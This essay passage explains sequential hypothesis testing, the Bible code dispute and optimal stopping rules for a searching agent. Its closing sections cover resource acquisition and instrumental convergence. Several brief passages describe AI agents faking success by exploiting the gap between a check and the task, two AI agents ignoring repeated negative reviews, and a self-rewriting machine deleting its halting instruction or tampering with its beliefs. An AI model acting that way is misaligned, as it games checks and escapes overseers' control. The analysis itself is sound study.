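The boundary grows extremely slowly. It reaches 1.96 near *n* = 900 and 3 near *n* = 10³⁹, and it reaches 5, the usual standard for a discovery in particle physics, only when *n* has more than 116,000 digits. Lucky runs can pass a threshold much earlier, but a physicist who insists on five standard deviations runs little risk of a false discovery in practice. An agent with free computing and no deadline has more chances to pass the threshold by luck. *Testing Hypotheses in Particle Physics* (2014) describes such a procedure, in which a physicist adds one event at a time and claims a discovery once the p-value falls below a fixed threshold. With no limit on the number of events, the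 chance of eventually making a false claim is 100% when there is nothing to discover.

Peeking is common among people too. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) cites an anonymous survey of over 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted deciding whether to collect more data after checking if their results were significant. The paper argues that statisticians should not merely disapprove of this but provide tests that remain valid whenever a researcher chooses to stop collecting data.

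Such tests work like bets against the null hypothesis. A gambler starts with one unit of money and bets on each digit at odds that would be fair if the digits were random. Suppose the gambler suspects that sevens make up 20% of the digits instead of 10%. One suitable bet multiplies the gambler's money by 2 when a seven appears and by 8/9 when any other digit does. If the digits are random, the average factor is

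0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1,

so the gambler gains nothing on average. If 20% of the digits really are sevens, the money grows by about 4.5% per digit and should reach 20 units after roughly 70 digits.

Jean Ville proved in 1939 that if a gambler in a fair game starts with one unit and can never go into debt, the chance of ever reaching 1/*a* units is at most *a*. To see why, suppose the gambler stops on reaching 20 units. The game is fair, so the average final amount cannot exceed the starting unit. If the gambler reached 20 units more than 5% of the time, those cases alone would push the average above one. The agent can therefore check for a pattern after every digit, report one once the bets have turned one unit into 20, and still have at most a 5% chance of ever making a false report.

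Because of this protection, a result that would pass an ordinary test may fall short. *Continuous Monitoring via Repeated Significance* (2024) shows that a test with no limit on its running time cannot keep a constant requirement for significance, although it can come arbitrarily close. In the betting test, the required sum stays at 20 units, but the gambler has to win back any money lost during unlucky stretches.

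### Testing an endless stream of patterns

The money a gambler ends up with is an e-value, a quantity that is never negative and averages at most 1 under the null hypothesis. Large e-values are evidence against the null hypothesis. They are convenient for an agent testing many patterns because an average of e-values is also an e-value, however strongly the tests depend on each other. In betting terms, the agent divides one unit of money among the candidate patterns and adds up what the bets return.

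P-values are harder to combine. In *On Online Control of False Discovery Rate* (2015), Javanmard and Montanari showed how to guarantee control of the false discovery rate for a stream of tests. In *Online Rules for Control of False Discovery Rate and False Discovery Exceedance* (2016), they proved that a broad class of alpha-investing rules also controls this rate. The proof requires each p-value for a true null hypothesis to be independent of the others. Tests for patterns in pi often violate this condition, because a block that contains 12 sevens also contains 11.

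The e-LOND method uses e-values and works under any kind of dependence. The agent first fixes a positive weight for each test, such as 6/(π²*t*²) for test *t*, so that the weights add up to at most 1. The level for test *t* is the overall limit multiplied by the weight for *t* and by one more than the number of discoveries so far. The agent reports a pattern if the pattern's e-value is at least 1 divided by this level. Each discovery makes later ones easier, as in alpha-investing.

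*Improving online FDR procedures via online analogs of e-closure and compound e-values* (Xu, Fischer and Ramdas, 2026) presents two ways to make e-LOND more powerful while keeping its guarantee. One re-evaluates all the earlier evidence at each test, which takes steps proportional to *t*² at test number *t*. The other carries over unused evidence from earlier tests and takes only about log *t* steps. At the millionth test, the first takes about a trillion steps and the second about 20. Both methods control a stricter quantity than the ordinary false discovery rate: the expected value of the highest share of false reports the agent reaches at any point. This suits an agent that could stop at any moment, perhaps just after an unlucky run of false reports.

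Such methods matter more now that AI systems generate hypotheses as well as test them. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models look for patterns in the behaviour of other AI models, such as how often an image generator makes the cat orange when asked for a cat in a kitchen. Without correction, between 40% and 95% of the reported patterns were false, depending on the method. The researchers then used half of each search's budget to propose patterns and the other half to test them on new data, using a version of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure for e-values. This reduced the false share to around the 10% target, but the searches found 36% fewer true patterns on average. A new method that adjusts to the number of hypotheses actually tested recovered some of the loss.

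New data help because they were not used to choose the pattern being tested. An agent that notices a shortage of sevens in one stretch of pi can check for the same shortage in the next stretch, where it counts as a single hypothesis named in advance. This is not possible with a one-off message, because there are no further digits to check.

### The Bible code

*Equidistant Letter Sequences in the Book of Genesis*, published in the journal *Statistical Science*, presented evidence for a hidden message in Genesis. Witztum, Rips and Rosenberg (1994) looked for words spelled by equally spaced letters, such as every fiftieth letter of the Hebrew text. They acknowledged that short words turn up this way in any long text, but claimed that related words appeared unusually close together when the text was written in rows around a cylinder.

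Witztum and colleagues paired the names of famous rabbis, all of whom lived long after Genesis was written, with their dates of birth or death. They first tried 34 rabbis with long entries in an encyclopedia. Then, to avoid any appearance of fitting the test to the data, they drew up a new list of 32 rabbis with shorter entries. They compared the true pairing of rabbis and dates with 999,999 random pairings, using four measures of closeness. On the best measure, the true pairing ranked fourth out of a million, a probability of 0.000004. They multiplied this by four to correct for using four measures and got 0.000016, or about 1 in 60,000. They found no such effect in a Hebrew translation of *War and Peace*, in the Book of Isaiah or in shuffled versions of Genesis. The journal's editor wrote that the referees were "baffled" and presented the paper as a puzzle.

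Five years later, McKay, Bar-Natan and colleagues (1999) argued in *Solving the Bible Code Puzzle* that the correction covered the four measures but not the many choices made before the test. Rabbis have many names, nicknames and acronyms, often with several spellings, and the original list used far fewer than half of them. The scholar who prepared the list later said he had relied partly on intuition and might choose differently another time.

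McKay and colleagues showed how much these choices could matter by making their own list for the same 32 rabbis. They kept 83 names from the original list, removed 20 and added 29. The new list gave a result of one in a million in *War and Peace* and nothing of interest in Genesis. Witztum objected that the changes broke the rules behind the original list. McKay's group replied that most of those rules had first appeared in a letter written nine or ten years after the lists, and that the original list did not follow them consistently.

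The *War and Peace* list proves that selection had enough freedom to produce a spectacular result, but not that anyone used it. McKay and colleagues therefore varied the original experiment in many small ways, such as writing the dates differently or changing the measure of closeness. Most variations weakened the result. Of the 255 possible combinations of eight date formats, the one in the original study was the best on two of four measures of success. McKay and colleagues did not conclude that Witztum's group had tried all these versions. A measure can also look specially selected when the names were chosen to suit it.

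The replications are more convincing, because they left less room for choice. A historian who had not seen the original names prepared new names for the same 32 rabbis, and the best p-value among the four measures was 0.233. For 26 rabbis from neither list, it was 0.404. A re-enactment of the second experiment, in which the historian followed the style of the first list, gave 0.254. The original result was also fragile. Removing four of the 32 rabbis weakened it from 1 in 60,000 to 1 in 30, and deleting 50 random letters from Genesis eliminated it. Surviving ancient fragments of the book differ from the modern text by far more than that.

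A simple count shows why the original correction was too small. Sixteen independent yes-or-no choices allow 65,536 versions of an experiment. If the results were due to chance alone and the versions were unrelated, the best one would typically reach a significance level of about 1 in 60,000. Versions that share most of their data are related, so reaching that level would take more than sixteen choices. But dozens of names were optional, and the list for *War and Peace* changed 49 of them.

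### What honest evidence costs

The strength of evidence can be expressed in bits. A p-value of one half is worth one bit, a quarter is worth two, and in general a p-value of *x* is worth log₂(1/*x*) bits. A level of 0.05 asks for 4.3 bits. With *m* candidate patterns, the Bonferroni limit is *a*/*m*, so the agent needs

log₂(1/*a*) + log₂(*m*) bits.

Each doubling of the number of candidates adds only one bit to the evidence the agent needs. A trillion candidates add about 40 bits, or 12 matching decimal digits at 3.3 bits each. If the pattern may start anywhere in the 314 trillion known decimals of pi, that adds another 48 bits. Altogether, a match of 28 digits would be enough. Even if each of the 10¹²⁰ operations in Lloyd's estimate for the whole universe had been a separate test, the correction would be about 400 bits, or 120 digits.

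A message like the one in *Contact* would pass easily. A picture of 100 by 100 digits in base 11 carries more than 34,000 bits if every digit fits the pattern. Even if 2¹⁰⁰⁰ different pictures would have counted as messages, allowing for all of them would subtract only 1,000 bits.

The agent's prior probability matters too, because a significance level limits how often chance produces a report and doesn't give the probability that a particular report is true. If *p* is one in a million, an overall error rate of 5% is far too high, since a false report would be much more likely than a real message. Lowering the error rate to about *p* takes 20 bits instead of 4.3, a difference of about five digits. An agent that doesn't know *m* in advance also needs more bits. With the 1/*t*² schedule, test 10¹² requires about 85 bits instead of 44. An agent that has found a long message can meet these requirements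 with little extra work, because it only has to compare more digits.

A loose test has the opposite problem. If the agent earns *R* for any pattern that passes at 0.05 without correction, random digits will give it a false positive after 20 independent tests on average. It uses about 20*c*, reports the false pattern and stops. A stricter fixed level *a* only raises the average resource use before a false positive, which is *c*/*a*. At *a* = 10⁻¹² the agent would need about a trillion tests, which a single computer could run. Resource use is limited in this case, but only because the agent can satisfy the goal without finding anything real. AI agents that fake success exploit a similar gap between passing a check and doing the task.

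Correcting the test removes this easy way to end the search. If pi contains no message, an agent with a 5% error rate for the whole search has at least a 95% chance of never reporting one. *Randomized and Exchangeable Improvements of Markov's, Chebyshev's and Chernoff's Inequalities* (2023) notes that people don't literally follow the rule of betting until their money reaches 1/*a*, because they might wait forever. That wouldn't deter an agent with *c* = 0, because its utility function has no penalty for computing. Each failed test uses up some of its permitted error and makes the next test stricter, but this affects only what the agent may report.

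## When it pays to give up

An agent that uses resources at each step has to weigh them against a chance of success that falls with each failure. Mathematicians call this an optimal stopping problem. When the target may be absent, the best policy is to give up after a certain number of failures, which depends only on *p*, *h*, *R* and *c*.

### The stopping rule

Suppose the target exists with probability *p* and that, if it does, every step has the same chance *h* of finding it. For the digit search, this means that pi either contains runs of *k* sevens as often as random digits would or contains none at all. There are two ways to fail *n* times in a row. Either the target exists and the agent has missed it every time, which has probability *p*(1 − *h*)ⁿ, or it doesn't exist, which has probability 1 − *p*. The agent's belief that the target exists is therefore

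*p*ₙ = *p*(1 − *h*)ⁿ / (*p*(1 − *h*)ⁿ + 1 − *p*).

The next step succeeds with probability *p*ₙ*h*, so on average it is worth *p*ₙ*hR* − *c*. The agent should stop as soon as

*p*ₙ*hR* < *c*.

Halac, Kartik and Liu (2016), in *Optimal Contracts for Experimentation*, use this rule as a benchmark for a firm that hires someone to work on a project that may be impossible. Solving for *n* gives the maximum number of steps:

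ln[*p*(*hR* − *c*) / ((1 − *p*)*c*)] / −ln(1 − *h*), rounded up.

An agent with *p* = 0.5, *h* = 0.01 and *c* = 1 should stop when its belief that the target exists falls below *c*/(*hR*). If *R* is 1,000, that threshold is 0.1, and the agent reaches it after 219 failures. If *R* is 1,000,000, the threshold is 0.0001, and the agent reaches it after 917 failures. Making the prize 1,000 times larger makes the search only about four times longer, because each failure multiplies the odds that the target exists by 0.99. Doubling a large prize adds only about 69 steps. The longer search also achieves little, lowering the chance of missing a target that exists from 11% to 0.01%.

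The effect of *h* is less obvious. With *R* = 1,000 and the other values unchanged, the limit first rises and then falls as the target gets easier to find:

| Chance of success per step, *h* | Maximum number of steps |
|---|---|
| Below 0.002 | 0 |
| 0.003 | 231 |
| 0.005 | 277 |
| 0.01 | 219 |
| 0.1 | 44 |
| 0.5 | 9 |

Halac and colleagues attribute this pattern to two opposing effects. A higher *h* makes the next step more valuable at any level of belief, but it also makes each failure stronger evidence that the target is absent. When *h* is very low, the target can be so hard to find that the agent shouldn't start.

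The rule does not depend on past spending, patience or the number of searchers. An agent that has already taken 218 steps has no extra reason to take another. Each step's cost and possible reward come in the same period, so an agent that discounts the future shrinks both by the same factor. *Contests for Experimentation* (Halac, Kartik and Liu) applies the rule to several people working on one problem, where belief depends on their combined effort. Ten people working at once should give up after the same total amount of work as one person, which takes them a tenth of the time.

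### Why one step ahead is enough

The rule compares stopping now with taking exactly one more step, although the agent could take many. To see why this is enough, consider a plan to take up to 50 more steps. To find the plan's value, multiply each step's expected net value by the chance that the agent gets that far without success, then add up the results. Each failure lowers the agent's belief that it can succeed, so if the first step has a negative net value, every later step does too, and the whole plan is worse than stopping now. If the first step has a positive net value, taking it and then stopping is better than stopping now.

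The textbook chapter *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* sets out the general theory. A problem is monotone if, once the one-step rule calls for stopping, it would also call for stopping at every later stage. The one-step rule is always optimal for such problems when there is a deadline. Without a deadline, monotonicity alone is not enough, but the rule is still optimal if the reward is bounded, the total cost never falls, and the payoff from stopping later and later approaches the payoff from never stopping. The digit search meets these conditions when *c* is above zero, because *R* is fixed and the total cost *nc* rises without limit, which matches the infinite cost of searching forever without success.

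The chapter applies the theory to proofreading. Suppose the number of misprints in a text has a Poisson distribution with mean 100, and each reading has a one-half chance of catching each remaining misprint. If a reading costs as much as two undetected misprints, the publisher should stop after five readings, because a sixth would catch only about 1.6 misprints on average. As in the digit search, the publisher can work out the limit before starting.

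If the payoff from stopping later and later doesn't approach the payoff from never stopping, the one-step rule can be the worst possible rule. Suppose an agent receives 1 − 1/*n* if it stops after *n* steps and nothing if it never stops. One more step always increases the payoff from stopping, so an agent that follows the rule never stops and receives nothing.

The one-step rule can also make an agent stop too early. Suppose there is a 0.5 probability that an object is in one of 100 drawers, and otherwise it is in none of them. One look shows whether a drawer holds the object. With *R* = 180 and *c* = 1, the first look is worth 0.9 on average and costs 1, so the rule says not to start. But searching until the object is found or all the drawers have been checked has an expected profit of 14.75. Each empty drawer raises the chance that the next one holds the object, from 1 in 200 at the start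 to 1 in 101 at the last drawer. This doesn't happen in the digit search, because there are always infinitely many positions left and ruling one out doesn't make the next more promising.

### Several places to look

In many searches the agent must also choose where to look. David Blackwell studied a case in which an object is known to be in one of several boxes, each with its own search cost and chance that a search will miss the object. He showed that the searcher minimizes the expected cost by always choosing the box with the highest chance of immediate success per unit of cost.

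In 1967 Milton Chew added to the search problem a place that cannot be searched. If the object is there, the search will never succeed, so the searcher also needs a rule for stopping. In the digit search, this place corresponds to the possibility that pi contains no run of *k* sevens, which has probability 1 − *p*.

Chew assumed that every search costs the same and that the searcher pays a penalty for giving up. Ross (1968), in *A Problem in Optimal Search and Stop*, let costs differ and included a reward for finding the object, which creates the same incentives as an equal penalty for giving up. Ross proved that if the reward is the same in every box, the searcher should either search the box with the highest chance of success per unit of cost or stop.

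If the rewards differ between boxes, it can make sense to search a box that offers none. In one of Ross's examples, the object is in the first box with probability 3/4 and in the second with probability 1/4, and searching the right box always finds it. Searching the first box costs 5, and finding the object there earns nothing. Searching the second costs 10, and finding it there earns 210. Starting with the second box has an expected profit of 42.5. Starting with the first has an expected profit of 45, because three times out of four the searcher finds the object there and doesn't pay to search the second.

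With several boxes, looking one step ahead may no longer be enough. Ross gives an example in which each search costs 50 and finding the object earns 100. The object is in the first box with probability 0.4 and in the second with probability 0.6. If it is in the first box, a search there always finds it; if it is in the second, a search there finds it 65% of the time. Every plan of one or two searches loses money on average. But searching the first box once and then, if needed, the second up to twice gains 2.15 on average, because a failure in the first box proves that the object is in the second. *Optimal Stopping in a Discrete Search Problem* shows that, with *m* searchable boxes and one unsearchable place, looking *m* steps ahead (one step for a single box) is enough if the penalty for giving up meets a certain condition.

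*Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) considers boxes that contain different rewards, of which the searcher can keep only one. Each box has a "reservation price", the sure reward that would make the searcher indifferent between taking it and opening the box. The searcher should open the boxes from highest to lowest reservation price, and stop when the best reward found so far is higher than the reservation price of every closed box.

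Weitzman's rule can rank a project with a small chance of a large success ahead of one that looks better in every other way. In his example, a firm can develop two technologies but will use only one. The first costs 15 and saves either 100 or 55, with equal probability. The second costs 20, takes twice as long, and saves 240 with probability 0.2 and nothing otherwise. At the interest rate Weitzman assumes, starting with the second is worth 56.3, compared with 55.9 for starting with the first. If the second technology succeeds, the firm can skip the first, and if it fails, the firm can still develop the first.

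For a box that contains *R* with probability *s* and is otherwise empty, the reservation price is *R* − *c*/*s*. This is positive only if *sR* is greater than *c*, so a searcher who has found nothing yet makes the same comparison as in the digit search. But Weitzman's boxes are independent, so the searcher learns nothing about the others from finding one empty. Weitzman listed this lack of learning among the model's limitations.

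### Free steps and certain targets

If *c* = 0, then *p*ₙ*hR* never falls below *c*, and the agent never stops. Free steps can also leave an agent with no best plan. In another of Ross's examples, finding the object earns 10. With probability 1/10 it is in a box where searching is free and succeeds half the time. With probability 9/10 it is in a box where searching costs 1 and always succeeds. However often the agent has tried the free box, it does slightly better by trying it once more before opening the other, since that might save it the cost. But an agent that keeps trying the free box never opens the other one and earns only 1 on average, while an agent that opens the second box after a few free tries earns about 9.

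Even a very small cost can restore a limit to the search. *The Duration of Optimal Stopping Problems* (2018) considers a seller who can wait as long as they like for a good offer but pays for each one they receive. If each offer costs 0.1% of the highest possible price, the best policy stops after about 22 offers on average. If each costs 1%, it stops after about seven. In the search for 130 sevens, *h* is about 10⁻¹³⁰, so with *R* = 1, any cost above 10⁻¹³⁰ per step keeps the agent from starting.

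If the searcher is certain that the target exists, *p* = 1 and the formula for *p*ₙ gives 1 however many steps have failed. The next step is then always worth taking if *hR* is greater than *c*, so the search has no limit even though steps are costly. Ross proved a similar result for an object known to be in one of several boxes. For each box, the cost of a search is divided by the reward times the chance that the search finds the object if it is there. If the results add up to less than 1, the searcher should never give up.

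This does no harm if the target exists. In the example with *h* = 0.01, the agent finds it after 100 steps on average. But if the agent is wrong, it searches forever and cannot learn from its failures. After 1,000 failures, an agent that began with *p* = 1 would still be certain that the target exists, while one that began with *p* = 0.5 would put the chance at about 1 in 23,000.

| Prior probability, *p* | Maximum number of steps (*h* = 0.01, *R* = 1,000, *c* = 1) |
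|---|---|
| 0.5 | 219 |
| 0.99 | 676 |
| 0.999999 | 1,594 |
| 1 | No limit |

An agent that is almost certain therefore behaves very differently from one that is completely certain. For pi, the evidence for normality justifies a *p* close to 1. Suppose an agent looking for 12 sevens has *p* = 0.999999, and the resources used in each step are worth half of what the step would be worth if the run certainly existed. The agent should give up after checking about 14 trillion positions without success. If runs of 12 sevens occur as often as expected, it will almost certainly have found one by then.

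### Unknown difficulty

An agent looking for 12 sevens can calculate *h*, but an agent looking for a proof usually cannot. Suppose a target certainly exists and every value of *h* between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The probability of *n* failures in a row is the average of (1 − *h*)ⁿ over all these values, which is 1/(*n* + 1). The probability of *n* + 1 failures in a row is 1/(*n* + 2). After *n* failures, the next step therefore fails with probability (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) and succeeds with probability

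1/(*n* + 2).

The agent should continue until *R*/(*n* + 2) falls below *c*, which takes about *R*/*c* steps. The limit is now proportional to the prize, so a prize a thousand times larger justifies searching a thousand times longer. The agent attributes its failures to the target being hard to find, and such a target may still be worth looking for.

Few searches get that far. If *R*/*c* is 1,000, only about one search in 1,000 reaches the limit, and the average search takes seven or eight steps. If *R*/*c* is a million, the average is still only about 14. Most values of *h* between 0 and 1 are large enough that the target turns up quickly. The worrying resource use comes from the rare searches that keep failing.

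Doubt about whether the target exists makes a large difference here too. If the target exists with probability 0.5 and *h* is unknown in the same way, the chance of success after *n* failures is 1/(*n* + 2)². The limit is then close to the square root of *R*/*c*. With *c* = 1, the four combinations compare as follows:

| What the agent believes | Maximum steps, *R* = 1,000 | Maximum steps, *R* = 1,000,000 |
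|---|---|---|
| *p* = 0.5, *h* = 0.01 | 219 | 917 |
| *p* = 0.5, *h* unknown | 30 | About 1,000 |
| *p* = 1, *h* unknown | About 1,000 | About 1,000,000 |
| *p* = 1, *h* = 0.01 | No limit | No limit |

*Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) models a solver who can work on existing approaches or pay to think of a new one. Each approach may be sound or flawed, and the whole problem may be easy or hard, so a failure could mean either that the approach is flawed or that the problem is hard. If the solver knows how hard the problem is, it never returns to an approach it has abandoned. If it doesn't know, its best policy is to alternate between trying new approaches and returning to old ones, because failures elsewhere suggest that the problem is hard and that an old approach may have needed more time. Because work on existing approaches is free in this model, the solver has no reason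 to give up on the problem once it has started.

### Research that may never end

Some searches can go on forever even though every step has a cost. *Never-ending Search for Innovation* (Benkert and Letina, 2025) describes a researcher with infinitely many possible projects, laid out along a line of length 1. With probability *p*, exactly one project leads to an innovation of value *v*, and each is equally likely to be the one. In each period the researcher chooses which stretch of the line to examine. The cost per unit of length rises without limit along the line.

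Benkert and Letina prove that if *p* is less than 1, the researcher should either never start or continue until the innovation is found. Starting is worthwhile if *pv* exceeds the cost per unit of length at the cheap end of the line. A search that starts goes on forever with probability at least 1 − *p*, the chance that there is nothing to find.

The reason is the same as with the drawers. Each failure lowers the researcher's belief that any project will work, but it raises the chance of success for each project that remains. If a fraction *x* of the line has proved useless, the chance of success per unit of length has risen from *p* to *p*/(1 − *px*). If the researcher plans to stop after a certain period, the last project examined should be barely worth its cost. But if that period ends without success, the next project costs only slightly more and is noticeably more promising, so stopping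 would be a mistake. The rising costs prevent the researcher from ever finishing the line.

An endless search doesn't have to use unlimited resources. In this model, the researcher keeps going by doing less and less in each period. The chance of success per unit of length always stays below *p*/(1 − *p*), so the researcher never examines a project that costs more than *pv*/(1 − *p*) per unit. The line has length 1, so total spending can never exceed *pv*/(1 − *p*) either. With *p* = 0.5, this limit equals *v*, the value of the innovation.

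Benkert and Letina conclude that outsiders should be cautious about telling a researcher to give up. They argue that setting an "alarm clock" for research projects, as earlier work suggested, could end a worthwhile search too soon. Their warning applies when only one option can succeed and failures make the remaining options look better. It does not apply to the digit search, where an alarm set for the 219th failure would go off exactly when the agent should stop.

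Knowing that someone else has succeeded also changes when a searcher should stop. In *Rediscovery*, Banchio and Malladi (2025) compare the researcher who first solved a problem with a student who gets it as homework and knows it has a solution. For the researcher, a bad result can be a sign that nothing works and that it is time to stop, but for the student it is always a reason to try something sufficiently different, because a good option exists and there are fewer places left where it could be.

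Their searcher stops even though success is certain in principle. The options lie on a line of length 1, similar options have similar quality, and at least one has a quality of 1. The searcher has no prior over where that option is, and chooses the plan with the best guaranteed payoff. A poor result also rules out nearby options, so the search cannot go on forever. If quality changes by at most one unit per unit of distance and each look reduces the payoff by 0.01, the formulas give a maximum of ten looks. The searcher accepts a quality of 0.905 on the first look and requires a higher quality on each later one. In the digit search, a failure at one position rules out almost nothing else, so certainty gives the agent a reason to continue but does not shorten the search.

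*Searching in the Dark and Learning Where to Look* (Malladi, 2023) studies a similar searcher with no guarantee that anything good exists. As the search becomes more complex, the searcher's effort rises and then falls. Halac and colleagues found the same pattern with a different model, which suggests that it doesn't depend on the details of either model.

### Costs, priors and rewards

The stopping rule depends only on the ratio of *R* to *c*, and a moderate error in this ratio does limited damage. If the agent in the main example believes that *c* is 0.1 when it is really 1, it searches for up to 458 steps instead of 219. Overestimating *c* is more serious, because the agent doesn't start if it believes that *c* is 10.

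If the cost per step falls over time, there can be no limit to how many steps are worth taking. In the main example, the agent's belief halves about every 69 failures once it is small. If the cost per step also halves every 69 steps, perhaps because the agent keeps finding more efficient methods, the next step is always worth taking. The total cost would never exceed 100, but the number of steps would have no limit. The low total would do little to reassure a designer who is worried about something that *c* leaves out, such as the number of computers in use.

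The prior is harder to check. Bayesian decision theory offers a natural way to decide when to stop, but as *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) notes, someone still has to specify the utility function and the model. A model that leaves out a possibility can lead the agent to stop too early or too late. For example, Benkert and Letina describe researchers studying how people catch malaria. If they don't find the parasite in soil, it may be somewhere else, or their methods may have missed it. An agent that ignores the second explanation will treat its failures as stronger evidence than they are that the parasite isn't in soil. If it gives that explanation too much weight, it can always blame its methods and start again.

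In *The Oil Searching Problem*, McGregor, Onak and Panigrahy do without a prior. They consider an algorithm for drilling at several sites when it is unknown how deep the oil is or whether there is any, and look for a good trade-off between the number of sources found and total drilling. This avoids a doubtful estimate of *p*, but someone still has to decide how much drilling a find is worth.

Even a well-specified rule helps only if the agent follows it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), two AI agents both kept their approach after repeated negative reviews.

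The prize must not grow too quickly either. If *c* stays at 1 but the prize doubles every 69 steps, the prize grows as fast as the agent's belief shrinks. Every planned stopping point then has a later one with a higher expected value, so no plan is best. An agent that always extends its plan will search forever and spend without limit if the target doesn't exist. An infinitely valuable prize has the same effect from the first step, because no finite cost can outweigh it while *p* and *h* are above zero.

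## What more resources buy a searching agent

An agent that is not penalized for taking more steps never has to stop searching. It has a reason to acquire more computers because the one it has will complete only so many steps before it wears out, loses power or someone switches it off. The lack of a penalty alone would not give it this reason, because it could keep using the same computer.

### From finding to acquiring

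Suppose the agent has enough resources for *N* steps. If the target exists, all of them miss it with probability (1 − *h*)ᴺ, so the agent's overall chance of success is

*p*(1 − (1 − *h*)ᴺ).

Resources for one more step add *ph*(1 − *h*)ᴺ to this chance. The addition shrinks as *N* grows but never reaches zero. These are the figures for *p* = 0.5 and *h* = 0.01:

| Steps available, *N* | Chance of success | Gain from doubling *N* |
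|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.048 | 0.043 |
| 100 | 0.317 | 0.116 |
| 1,000 | 0.49998 | 0.00002 |
| 10,000 | Just under 0.5 | About 10⁻⁴⁴ |

Going from 1,000 to 2,000 steps adds only about 0.00002 to the probability of success, but a maximiser with no costs still prefers 2,000. An agent that pays 1 per step for a prize of 1,000 gives up after 219 failures, so it would not take a 220th step unless the new equipment also lowered the cost of each step.

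When the target is very rare, each extra computer adds almost as much to the chance of success as the one before. In the search for 130 sevens, that chance is almost exactly *phN* for any *N* far below 10¹³⁰, so the millionth computer adds almost as much as the first. In the search for 12 sevens, extra computers lose most of their value after a few trillion positions.

Extra computers also help an agent that has no fixed number of steps but could be interrupted at any time. Suppose that after each step there is a chance *d* that the search ends for good. The agent then succeeds with probability

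*ph*/(*h* + *d* − *hd*).

If *d* is 0.01 and the other values are unchanged, this is about 0.25. Cutting the risk of interruption by a factor of ten raises it to 0.455. Running ten computers in parallel, so that the agent takes ten steps in the time of one, raises it to 0.457, so a well-guarded power supply and nine more computers are worth about the same to this agent. If nothing could ever interrupt the search and early success were worth no more than late success, a single computer would give the agent the full 0.5, and more computers would add nothing.

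Bostrom similarly writes that an agent can use more computing power to run faster and for longer, and spare matter to build backups and defences. He adds that self-copying space probes would let an agent acquire resources with very little effort, since one successful probe could begin colonising much of the observable universe. Even a slight benefit would then justify the effort. An agent that cared only about its home planet could still use distant resources to calculate better plans for it and to protect it.

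An agent can also use resources for research. An algorithm that tests positions twice as fast is worth as much as twice the computers, and one that calculated where a run begins would replace the search. But a proof that pi contains no run of 130 sevens would be worth nothing to an agent with *c* = 0. As Bostrom notes, in standard models information is valuable only insofar as it improves the agent's decisions, and this agent would earn nothing whether it had the proof or searched forever without it. If steps cost 1 and the prize is 1,000, a reliable answer to whether the target exists is worth about 159 to the agent in the example above, because it would avoid a hopeless search and never give up on a real target.

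### After the target is found

An agent that has found its run of sevens may still want more computers to over-verify the result, like Bostrom's maker of 32 paperclips. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considered a machine told to make exactly one million paperclips and argued that it would never be certain it had succeeded, because it could always assign some probability to having hallucinated the paperclips or having false memories of making them.

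The same is true in mathematics. A commenter on *A Little Puzzle about Termination*, a post about the 32-paperclip machine on the discussion forum LessWrong, pointed out that an AI asked for just ten decimals of pi would also use everything within reach to check them.

The value of a recheck is easy to work out. Let *e* be the probability that the agent's answer is wrong, *r* the chance that a check reveals an existing error, and *s* the chance that the agent can still correct it. One more check is worth

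*e* × *r* × *s* × *R*,

minus its cost. With *e* = 0.01, *r* = 0.9, *s* = 1 and *R* = 1, the first check is worth 0.009. If it finds no error, *e* falls to about 0.001, and the next check is worth about a tenth as much. The eleventh is worth about 10⁻¹². If each check costs a millionth of *R*, the agent stops after four. If checks are free, it never stops.

This calculation assumes that every check could catch any error. In practice, rerunning the same program on the same machine tends to repeat the same mistakes. After a few passes, most of the remaining doubt is about errors that another pass would also miss. The agent then gains more from using a different formula, new hardware or an independent copy of itself, all of which take more resources than repeating the same check.

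If the agent cannot correct an error, *s* is zero and a check has no value, no matter how much doubt remains. Suppose the agent may send only one report and can never change it. It has no reason to check the report after sending it, but it does have a reason to check beforehand, because each clean check makes the answer more likely to be right. Reporting after one more check is therefore always slightly better than reporting now. If checking carries no penalty and there is no deadline, the agent never reports and gets no reward. If the reward instead depends on the final answer on record, the agent can report at once, but it then has a reason to keep checking forever.

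*A Little Puzzle about Termination* considers whether a lower standard of certainty would help, such as a goal of having made the paperclips with 99% probability. It argues that the machine only has to *be* 99% certain and doesn't have to know that it is, so it doesn't need to keep checking whether it has reached 99%, even if it could never be sure of that. A program instructed to halt when a stored probability passes 0.99 will halt at that point, whatever else it is unsure of.

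Several commenters doubted that this would restrain a more capable machine. If the machine's goal is still to be as certain as possible and it can rewrite itself, it has a reason to delete the instruction. Putting the 99% into the goal itself removes that reason, but then the machine could succeed by tampering with its own beliefs. Another commenter preferred to penalize the machine for the resources it uses. This needs no rule about certainty, because each further check is worth less than the last, until its value falls below the penalty for running it.

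### The instrumental convergence thesis

Searching and rechecking are examples of a more general pattern. According to Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, some means would make success more likely across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists survival, keeping one's present goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. But he allows that acquiring resources may not be worthwhile for an agent that can't easily gather or use them, and that an agent arriving after its rivals may find none left.

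The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) that the thesis conflates claims that need separate support. One claim is that certain means would help many agents, and another is that many agents will pursue them. The argument that AI could cause a catastrophe needs a still stronger claim, that agents will pursue these means far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, illustrates the difference between the first two claims. Being a billionaire might help Gallow achieve many things, but Gallow is unlikely to try to become one, because the attempt would take too much time and might fail.

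In the digit search, the first claim follows from the formula for success, since more steps always give a better chance. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin worries that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. The digit search answers this worry, because here a means promotes the goal if it makes a correct report more likely. Whether the agent will pursue more resources, and how far, depends on what it would have to give up.

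Benson-Tilsen and Soares built a formal model of a universe divided into regions. The agent's utility is the sum of the values it gives to each region's final state. Some actions require resources and some produce them. A "cheap lunch" is a course of action in one region that replaces the resources it uses and yields something extra, as a solar panel generates more energy than was used to make it.

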